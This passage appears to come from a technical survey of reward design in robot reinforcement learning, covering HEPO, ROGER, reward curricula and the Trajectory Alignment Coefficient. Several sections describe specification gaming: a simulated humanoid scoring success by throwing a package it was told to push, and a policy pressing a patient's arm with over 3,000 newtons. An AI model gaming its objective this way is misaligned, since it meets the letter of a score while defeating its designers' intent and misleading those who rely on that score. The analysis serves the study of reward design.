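Ratings are hard to use as a replacement score. The two raters' rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 shared clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. The vision-language model that judged the same policies did worst on the high-scoring ones, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. An outer loop that relied on this model would get its least reliable ratings when choosing among its best candidates.

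### A package delivered by throwing it

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied a task that shows more clearly how a robot can succeed without doing what was intended. A simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With rewards written by Eureka, the robot delivered the package in 95% of episodes, but by throwing it. The vision-language model GPT-4.1 gave the videos an average rating of 0.29 out of 1 for how well they followed the instruction.

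Only Eureka's reward is a clear case of success by the wrong means. According to a caption in the paper, a human-written reward also succeeded by similar means, but the detailed results list a success rate of zero for that reward, and the introduction describes a robot that reached the box but failed to deliver it.

Eureka received the same written instruction as the new method, Reward Design Agent (RDA), but the instruction didn't help much because nothing in Eureka's outer loop measured whether the policy followed it. Eureka revised its rewards using only the success rate and statistics on the reward terms, and a throw scores as well as a push on those measures.

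RDA has another model, GPT-5, score every stage of the task from images of each trained policy. In one run, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. In a weighted sum, a fast enough push can make up for missing hand contact, but multiplication removes the reward for pushing when either hand is away from the box. Over five rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and the robot kept delivering the package. The new contact score is still a proxy, because it measures how close the hands are to the back of the box, not whether they touch it.

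These ratings also need caution. The model that guided the search and the model that graded the result came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. On a basketball task, RDA's policies got a perfect rating for following the instruction but never succeeded, while Eureka's succeeded a third of the time. Across all four humanoid tasks, RDA had the higher average rating (0.70 compared with 0.47), but Eureka had the higher success rate (0.52 compared with 0.42).

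### Choosing a score

An unnatural gait is arguably a failure only if the designer wanted a natural one. Someone who only wants to know how fast a simulated Humanoid can move has no reason to mark it down for flailing its arms. Throwing the package is also a solution by HumanoidBench's own standard, because the success test for the package task checks only whether the package arrives. The benchmark doesn't provide written instructions for the task. Lee and colleagues added the wording about standing behind the package and pushing it.

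Specification gaming occurs when an agent satisfies its objective as literally written without achieving the intended outcome. DeepMind (2020) argued in a blog post that exploiting such a loophole is a legitimate result when researchers are testing how well a learning algorithm collects reward, but a problem when they are testing whether the reward captures the outcome they intended.

The reply doesn't cover every case, because designers rarely write down everything they want. In one Assistax task, a policy that any designer would reject scored well on the benchmark's reward while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reply does imply that designers should decide, before tuning, which behaviours would make a high-scoring policy unacceptable, and check whether the score can detect them.

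Knox and colleagues offer two checks that apply to external scores as well as rewards. The simpler one is to take two outcomes where nobody disputes which is better and see whether the score ranks them correctly. For example, a car left parked is better than a car that crashes halfway to its destination, yet seven of the nine driving rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher value.

The other check asks how much risk a score accepts. Let *G* be the score of an outcome. A policy that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise crashes is exactly as good as staying parked when

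$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 20 points for a crash. A 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 60% of trips finish without a crash, so driving scores higher on average even if almost 40% of trips end in one. By the researchers' rough estimate, none of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old for driving to score higher than staying parked.

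The same test applies to distance as the score on Humanoid. A policy that runs at 6 metres per second and falls halfway through every episode covers as much ground as one that moves at 3 metres per second and never falls, so they get the same score. The designer may not mind which one is chosen in a simulator, but the first would be useless on an expensive robot.

A fall penalty in the score would separate the two robots, but it needs a weight, and adding enough weighted terms turns the external score into another shaped reward to tune. A limit is often easier to set than a weight. The designer can discard every policy that falls in more than, say, 1% of episodes or exceeds a safe contact force, then rank the rest by distance. Choosing the thresholds still takes judgement, but they are in physical units, and published safety standards exist for contact force.

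Reporting several scores side by side also helps. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement, which is when the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver who steps in often will lower this figure but raise the distance per collision by preventing collisions. Either number alone could mislead, but together they give a somewhat clearer picture. For a walking robot, a designer could report distance, fall rate and peak force together. Naturalness is harder to measure in a way that people agree on, so a designer who cares about it should watch videos of the best few policies before choosing one.

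## Ways to use shaping terms without hand-balanced weights

A designer can also set limits during training, which can partly replace weights. HEPO sets a minimum level of task performance, and ROGER sets maximum values for quantities such as body tilt. A reward curriculum delays some of the terms instead of changing their weights. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a set of weights with a person's ranking of recorded episodes before any training. All four methods reduce tuning, but the designer still has to supply limits, a schedule or a ranking, and these can also be wrong.

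### HEPO and a minimum task performance

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, describe a method they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The designer has a task reward *r*, whose discounted total *J* stands for the external score, and a shaped reward *h* with total *H*, which they call the heuristic reward. Training on *J* + λ*H* would leave the designer to choose λ. Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) instead solves

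$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

where π_H is a second policy that trains on the heuristic reward alone. The main policy must do at least as well on the task as this one.

A standard way to enforce such a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier α, which acts as a price for breaking it:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) + \alpha\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\right]$$

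The main policy can't change *J*(π_H), so it faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward (1 + α)*r* + *h* at each step. The multiplier α is therefore a reward weight that the algorithm sets during training. It rises when the main policy does worse than π_H on the task, which gives the task reward more weight, and falls when the main policy does better, though never below zero.

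HEPO estimates the gap between the two policies from advantages. An advantage *A* is how much better an action is than a policy's average behaviour in the same state. The update uses data from both policies:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A_r^{\pi_H}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\left[A_r^{\pi}\right]\right)$$

Here η is the step size. The first average estimates how far the main policy is ahead on the task, and the second estimates how far the heuristic policy is ahead. The raw estimates were unstable, so HEPO uses the median of the last eight. Each policy collects half the episodes and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more simulated steps than ordinary PPO.

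On Isaac Gym's Ant and Humanoid, the task reward is the progress made at each step. The heuristic reward already includes this progress term with a weight of 1, so the main policy trains on (2 + α) times progress plus the other terms. For these robots, HEPO in effect tunes the progress weight during training and keeps it at or above twice the default. It does not change the ratios between the survival bonus, the posture terms and the effort penalties.

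Lee, Hong and Agrawal tested HEPO on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 tasks in which two robot hands manipulate objects, with five seeds each. For the manipulation tasks, they used a success-or-failure task reward. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the heuristic policy scores 1 on average, then took the mean of the middle half of the runs.

| Training method | Scaled task score |
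|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two, equal weights | 0.84 |
| HuRL (changes the heuristic's influence on a schedule) | 0.70 |
| EIPO (minimum set by a policy trained on the task reward alone) | 0.27 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating the heuristic reward alone in a random pair of runs, a modest advantage. The comparison with the plain sum is less informative because the researchers tried several values of λ on three tasks, chose λ = 1, and used it on all 29. An outer-loop search on each task might have found better values.

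The score of 0.02 for potential-based shaping is evidence against turning an existing shaped reward into a potential without redesigning it. Lee, Hong and Agrawal used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, so an agent gets extra reward only while its heuristic reward is rising. An Ant running at a steady speed gets almost nothing from the shaping. In theory, potential-based shaping cannot change the optimal policies. Lee, Hong and Agrawal conclude that this guarantee rarely holds in practice, but their experiment doesn't test it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shaping will help an agent learn. Jeon and colleagues had better results with potentials they designed for particular postures.

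### Rewards written by twelve students

HEPO's gains were larger with less polished rewards. Lee, Hong and Agrawal asked twelve graduate students to write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students trained policies, watched the videos and revised their rewards, with one group using HEPO and the other PPO. The researchers then trained policies with both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO 0.44, on a scale where 1 is PPO's result with the benchmark's own reward.

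With five of the rewards, PPO already scored about 1.5 to 1.6, well above its result with the benchmark's carefully engineered reward, and HEPO scored about 2.1. With three others, PPO scored between 0.30 and 0.66, while HEPO scored between 0.96 and 2.01. These three are the best evidence that HEPO can make up for poor weights, because they resembled the benchmark's reward but weighted the terms differently.

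With the remaining four rewards, both algorithms failed almost completely. Two of the four had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Across all twelve rewards, the correlation between HEPO's and PPO's scores was 0.9.

This dependence on the heuristic arises because the constraint only requires the main policy to match the heuristic policy. Suppose the heuristic policy for Humanoid has learned to stand still. It makes no progress, so a main policy that also stands still meets the constraint without any increase in α. The doubled distance weight might still get the robot moving, but the constraint would not. In a test on three tasks, including Ant, the researchers used a policy trained on the task reward alone to set the minimum. That policy was usually weaker, and the results were sometimes worse than with the heuristic reward alone.

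HEPO also needs a task reward that can be computed during training, whereas an outer-loop search can use a score measured afterwards. If that task reward is wrong, a larger α makes the problem worse. For example, a success-or-failure reward for delivering a package would be the same whether the package was pushed or thrown, so it would not steer HEPO toward pushing.

### ROGER and physical limits

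HEPO doesn't limit what a robot does while it learns, which matters when the robot is heavy and expensive. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjust the weights to keep the robot within physical limits throughout training. Their method, Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation (ROGER), separates a primary reward *R*₀, such as speed, from penalties *R*ᵢ, such as sideways tilt. The designer gives each penalty a threshold τᵢ, and the method sets the weights, which they call gains:

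$$x_i = \frac{\tilde R_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad \Delta = \min\Big(\sum_j x_j^2,\; 1\Big), \qquad \lambda_0 = 1-\Delta, \qquad \lambda_i = \Delta\,\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The total reward is λ₀*R*₀ minus the sum of the penalties, each multiplied by its own gain. R̃ᵢ is a conservative estimate of penalty i, based on both the average and the variation across recent episodes.

Suppose sideways and forward tilt both have a threshold of 0.2 radians. If both estimated tilts are zero, speed has a weight of 1 and the penalties have a weight of zero. If both are 0.1 radians, each *x* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.5, so speed has a weight of 0.5 and each penalty has a weight of 0.25. If one tilt reaches 0.2 radians, the weight on speed drops to zero and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt.

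Because the rule adds the squared ratios, the limits are stricter in combination than individually. Two tilts of 0.14 radians remove nearly all the weight from speed, although each is well below its threshold. With more constraints, the robot would have to stay even farther from each limit.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested ROGER in simulation on the Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. They set both tilt thresholds at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and trained for 500 episodes. The robot reached 0.6 metres per second, about as fast as when it trained on speed alone. Training on speed alone led to tilts of more than 30 degrees, whereas with ROGER the robot exceeded a threshold only once in 50,000 steps.

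Two other methods also limited the tilt. With a fixed penalty, whose weight was chosen by grid search, the robot exceeded a threshold three times in 25,000 steps. It never did so with CRPO, an earlier method that ignores the primary reward while a constraint is broken. With either method, the robot reached only about 0.3 metres per second. The paper reports a 50% advantage for ROGER, but by these figures the robot was twice as fast with ROGER.

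The researchers then trained a real B1 from scratch. It never fell in five trials of 300 episodes, each of which took a little under an hour, and it was walking at about 0.3 metres per second by episode 250. It took short steps and barely lifted its feet, which helped it stay within the tilt limits while it tried new movements.

The safety record is partly due to the controller, which produces rhythmic leg movements and varies its parameters once per episode. This is much smoother than adding noise to every action. The researchers also locked the hip joints that move the legs sideways. A standard neural network might not have been as safe.

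They tried such a network, trained with PPO, on MuJoCo's Hopper. ROGER's policies travelled 6.6 metres, 20% farther than policies trained with the default weights, and used 57% less torque. CRPO's policies went about as far as ROGER's but used more torque. Hopper still fell during training, because a small change in its movements can quickly upset its balance. The default weights are a weaker baseline than weights tuned for distance would be.

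ROGER replaces the penalty weights with thresholds in physical units, which an engineer can often take from the hardware's limits. But it doesn't balance the terms within the primary reward. For Hopper, that reward included both speed and the survival bonus, and their ratio stayed fixed. A Humanoid that stands still barely tilts and uses little torque, so a primary reward that includes a bonus for staying upright would keep nearly its full weight. The Humanoid's first unsteady steps would increase the tilt and reduce the weight on speed. The four-legged robot didn't have this problem because its primary reward was speed alone.

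The designer also has to think of every limit that matters. A threshold on tilt does not prevent hard footfalls, for example. If a threshold is too strict, the robot learns more slowly or ends up with a cautious gait. When Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong halved the thresholds for Hopper, the robot spent longer reducing its penalties before it started moving forward.

### Learning the task before the other terms

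A robot could avoid the standing trap if it learned to move before the effort costs applied. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the shaped reward into base terms, which help the agent learn the task, and auxiliary terms, which describe how it should behave. Training has two phases:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}} & \text{in the first phase} \\ r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}} & \text{in the second phase} \end{cases}$$

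The replay buffer stores both parts of the reward for every step, so after the switch the agent can reuse its earlier experience with the full reward. This reuse requires an off-policy algorithm such as SAC or TD3.

The switch happens automatically once the policy's training loss has stayed below a threshold for 20,000 steps. These algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, and the policy's loss is essentially minus that estimate. A loss below −50 therefore means that the agent expects a return of more than about 50. The right threshold depends on the size of the reward, and Freitag and colleagues used different values for different tasks.

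They tested the curriculum on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and added a penalty for large actions to each. They compared it with training on the full reward from the start, using two algorithms and two penalty weights, which gives 60 comparisons with four seeds each. In the paper's tables, the curriculum had the higher average in 36 comparisons and the lower average in 23. The ranges of one standard deviation around the averages didn't overlap in only eight comparisons. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's description of the curriculum as equal or better in almost all cases.

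All eight favoured the curriculum, and all came from two tasks, Finger Spin and Walker Run. In Finger Spin, a robot finger has to keep an object rotating. An agent trained using SAC with the full reward from the start didn't learn the task, and its average return was −118. With the curriculum, the average return was 545 or 630, depending on the penalty weight used in training. In Walker Run, the curriculum similarly let a two-legged robot learn more of the task before the penalty could discourage it from moving.

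The curriculum made little difference where small actions already suit the task, as in balancing a pole. It also didn't help when the agent couldn't learn the base reward. On Fish Swim, for example, no SAC run reached the second phase. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of curriculum, also found that it works best when the agent can learn the task but the auxiliary terms discourage the exploration it needs.

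### The weight that remains in the second phase

Freitag and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The base reward was 100 points for arriving plus a term for progress along a planned path. Three auxiliary terms covered smooth driving, a target speed and staying close to the path. At higher auxiliary weights, the agents without the curriculum got stuck early in training. SAC with the curriculum had a high success rate at every weight from 0 to 1, and a weight of 0.2 gave the best overall reward.

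The choice of weight still affects which behaviour the final reward favours. Each auxiliary term ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers allowed positive values so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash early to escape the penalties, but positive values also give it a reason to keep driving instead of arriving. With a weight of *w*, the terms together add at most 3*w* per step, or a discounted total of up to 300*w* if the discount factor is 0.99 and the episode has no time limit. Arriving earns 100 immediately and ends the episode. If *w* is below one third, arriving is always worth more than the auxiliary reward the robot would give up. At a weight of 1, a robot that earned more than 1 point per step from the auxiliary terms could do better by never arriving.

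The high success rate at a weight of 1 may therefore depend on behaviour learned in the first phase, since agents that trained on the full reward from the start did much worse. In a separate test on three control tasks, resetting the policy network at the switch removed much of the benefit. Longer training in the second phase could gradually undo that behaviour if the full reward favours a different policy, but the experiments didn't test this.

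The designer still has to decide which terms to learn first. For the wheeled robot, the first phase worked best with only the goal and progress terms, and adding any one of the auxiliary terms slowed learning. The split is less obvious for Humanoid. The control cost could wait until the second phase, but the survival bonus fits neither group well. Including it in the base reward keeps the standing trap, but if it is left out, the robot may never learn a gait, as Reda and colleagues found with Walker2D.

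### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

HEPO, ROGER and the curriculum all need a training run before the designer finds out whether the reward is any good. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, gives a quicker check. Somebody who knows the task compares pairs of recorded episodes, or trajectories, and says which is better. The designer then calculates the return of each episode under the proposed weights and counts how often the two rankings agree. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the formula as

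$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the invented Humanoid example has a jogger as well as the stander and the walker. The jogger stays up for all 1,000 steps at 2 metres per second, with a total force cost of 1,000. A designer who cares about distance ranks the jogger first, the walker second and the stander last. The default weights give undiscounted returns of 7,400 for the jogger, 1,700 for the walker and 5,000 for the stander. These returns put two of the three pairs in the designer's order and reverse the walker and the stander, so the coefficient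 is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

If the designer lowers the survival weight to 0.5, the returns become 2,900, 800 and 500, and the coefficient rises to 1. At a survival weight of exactly 0.875, the walker and the stander tie, and the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

The discount factor also affects the result. At 0.97, the default weights give discounted returns of about 247 for the jogger, 283 for the walker and 167 for the stander. The coefficient is again 0.33, but now the reward wrongly ranks the walker above the jogger. Lowering the survival weight wouldn't correct that order, because the walker is faster until it falls and discounting gives little weight to most of what it loses afterwards. It is therefore useful to check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

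### Eleven practitioners and eight weights

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose weights. They asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight reward weights in LunarLander. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs with the researcher's preferences. Every participant could also see each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change to the weights.

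The researchers then trained SAC agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the probe landed on the target pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for those who didn't. Seeing the coefficient reduced tuning only slightly, from an average of 50 adjustments to 44, but participants who saw it reported a workload about 30% lower.

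| Saw the coefficient | Final coefficient | Success rate | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0.00 | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0.00 | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0.00 | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0.00 | 79 |

The sample is very small. The difference in success rate was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Only one of the five participants without the coefficient produced a reward that worked. A second success would have doubled that group's average.

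The table also shows that a high coefficient doesn't guarantee a useful reward. An agent trained with one participant's reward never landed on the pad, even though that reward's coefficient was 0.68, higher than the 0.62 of a reward that produced a landing every time. The two rewards had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely. The unsuccessful one had a larger penalty for tilting and subtracted 0.1 points for each step with an engine on, so 100 steps of using the main engine would cancel the 10 points for a safe landing. The engine penalty may have discouraged the agent from using the engines before it had learned to land, though the study didn't test the two penalties separately.

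The coefficient can miss such a problem because it compares finished episodes. It measures whether good landings get more reward than bad ones, but not whether an untrained agent can learn to land with that reward. It also covers only the recorded behaviour, so Muslimani and colleagues collected clips from agents trained on several rewards to get more variety.

### Learning the weights from rankings

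Since hand tuning remained slow even with the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs swap places, so gradient methods can't optimise it directly. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\right]$$

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are the returns of the two episodes, and *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in return. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, a pair that the reward ranks very wrongly has little further effect on the weights, which limits the damage from mistaken preferences.

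Rankings didn't match a well-tuned reward on LunarLander or Hopper. On LunarLander, the learned weights gave a success rate of 0.70, about the same as that of the participants who saw the coefficient, while the default reward reached 1.00. On Hopper, a neural network learned the whole reward from human ratings, and the resulting policies earned about 1,011 points, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the benchmark's own reward.

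The results were better in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where the researchers ranked recorded drives by lap time instead of asking people. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 for progress along the track, up from the default of 1.0, and left the other weights fixed. The average best lap dropped from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. A designer could rank recorded Humanoid episodes by distance in the same way, but that ranking would measure good walking no better than distance does.

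Human rankings can also introduce mistakes. In the LunarLander clips, when both attempts failed, the person comparing them sometimes preferred a quick crash to a long hover before a crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. That is a reasonable way to compare two failures, but a reward that follows it closely may encourage an agent early in training to crash quickly, when hovering could be a step towards learning to land.
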